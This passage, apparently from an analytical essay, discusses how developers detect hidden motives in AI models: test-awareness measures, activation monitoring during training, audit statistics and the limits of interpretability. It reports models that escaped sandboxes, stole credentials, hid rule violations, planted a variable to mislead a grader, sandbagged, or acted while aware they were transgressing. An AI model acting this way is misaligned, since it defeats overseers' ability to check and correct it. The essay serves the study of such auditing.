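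Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence against the second reading. They sampled 50 tokens from each Opus 4.6 transcript and checked whether any of the descriptions mentioned a test. Such mentions were rare in real conversations, including ones flagged for harmful content. If suspecting a test were a normal step in recognising misuse, these mentions should have been common in the flagged conversations.

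Awareness was more common in safety and capability tests. On 10 of 16 tests, more than 5% of transcripts showed signs of it, and on seven of those the model never expressed it in words. But the measure misses cases. On a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, it found less awareness than the model stated openly, because it covers only 50 tokens of a very long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the measure only for comparing tests or conditions.

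Anthropic built internal monitoring into the training of its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced in April. *Section 4b* of an independent summary of the card describes an automated pipeline that sampled transcripts during post-training and looked for active features related to deception, reward hacking and awareness of tests. According to the same summary's *Overview*, early versions escaped from sandboxes, stole credentials and covered up rule violations, and features for concealment and manipulation were active as they did so. In one training task, the model used a macro even though the instructions forbade macros, and added a variable, "No_macro_used=True". The model gave no reason for this in its written output, but the natural language autoencoder described it as a trick to mislead a grader.

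These findings are about the model's motives, or at least about what it represented while it broke the rules. They didn't determine whether Anthropic released the model. *Overview* attributes the restricted release to the model's hacking abilities, and says the final version scored better than earlier models on nearly every safety measure. It also reports that steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, an odd result that should worry anyone planning to improve a model's character by making it more cheerful.

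Later cards describe similar findings. Mythos 5, from June 2026, still sometimes takes reckless actions to reach a user's goal, and Anthropic writes that the model's internals indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive while it takes them. Apparently, the model can represent that an action breaks the rules and still take it. Anthropic nevertheless rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly equal to that of Opus 4.8 and better than that of most earlier Claude models.

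OpenAI's published safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, rely more on what the model writes and does. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes monitoring of all the model's actions and written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. *Path to Astra* describes classifiers, added for GPT-5.6, that do read activations, but they are meant to detect users attempting cyber abuse, not what the model is pursuing.

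Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, and that some researchers are worried because the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in an update six days after publication, states that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### Finding a motive and ruling one out

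Certifying that a model has no hidden motive is much harder than showing that it has one. One convincing line of evidence is enough to show that a motive exists, but an audit that finds nothing means little unless it would have detected a hidden motive if there were one.

Suppose one model in ten has a hidden bad goal and the audit never raises a false alarm. In AuditBench, the best tool found 86.6% of the planted behaviours in the easiest models. An audit that good would lower the probability of a bad goal from 10% to

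0.1 × 0.134 / (0.1 × 0.134 + 0.9) ≈ 1.5%.

At a 22.2% success rate, the average on the hardest models, the same clean result lowers the probability only to about 8%. Nobody knows which of these groups a new commercial model resembles.

False alarms matter as well. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors had to distinguish models that deliberately underperformed from models that were weaker. External tests and simple internal methods didn't do this consistently. Further training restored the full abilities of the deliberate underperformers, but it could also improve the weaker models, which made them look as if they had been underperforming on purpose.

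The argument that interpretability could provide certainty is reasonable. A deceptive model can write whatever its examiners want to read, but it should find it much harder to fake the computation behind the words. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically, whereas now they can only discover them by trial. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) writes that he no longer believes interpretability is the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He thinks the argument holds external tests to a standard that internal ones don't meet either. Current tools make errors, researchers have no ground truth to compare them with, and a search that finds no deception can't rule out that the researchers missed it.

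One commenter on the post proposes a way around the last problem. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another answers that explanations so far account for at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have studied. A third doubts that 99.9% would be enough, since many pieces that each make sense could still combine into something nobody expected. Nanda makes the same objection to Cammarata's claim about legible neurons.

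Nanda's pessimism is partly a forecast about future research. He says he isn't very confident in it, and it excludes the possibility that large numbers of AI researchers will transform the field. He recommends combining imperfect methods, because internal checks may catch what external ones miss. Combining methods only helps if they fail on different cases. Two checks that each miss 30% of bad models would together miss 9% if their errors were independent, but still 30% if they missed the same ones. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about Anthropic's audits, in which most of the evaluating models belong to the same family as the model being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

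Another commenter on Nanda's post thinks internal evidence may be more useful for commercial models than for the model organisms in research papers. Companies put far more effort into making a product sound friendly, so what it says may be a worse guide to its internals. If so, the external tools that did best in AuditBench could have a smaller advantage on commercial models.

A narrower kind of certification may be possible. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's usual audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. The researchers conclude that the audit would reveal whether current Claude models were openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. They limit the claim to open sabotage because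 they hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide it. The sample is also too small to show how reliable the audit is, since one that catches only half of all saboteurs would still catch three out of three one time in eight.

A check that ruled out sabotage would not show whether a model has the values its developers tried to give it. A model with no hidden goal could pass the check and still ignore the forty overcharged customers while merging the electricity company's records.
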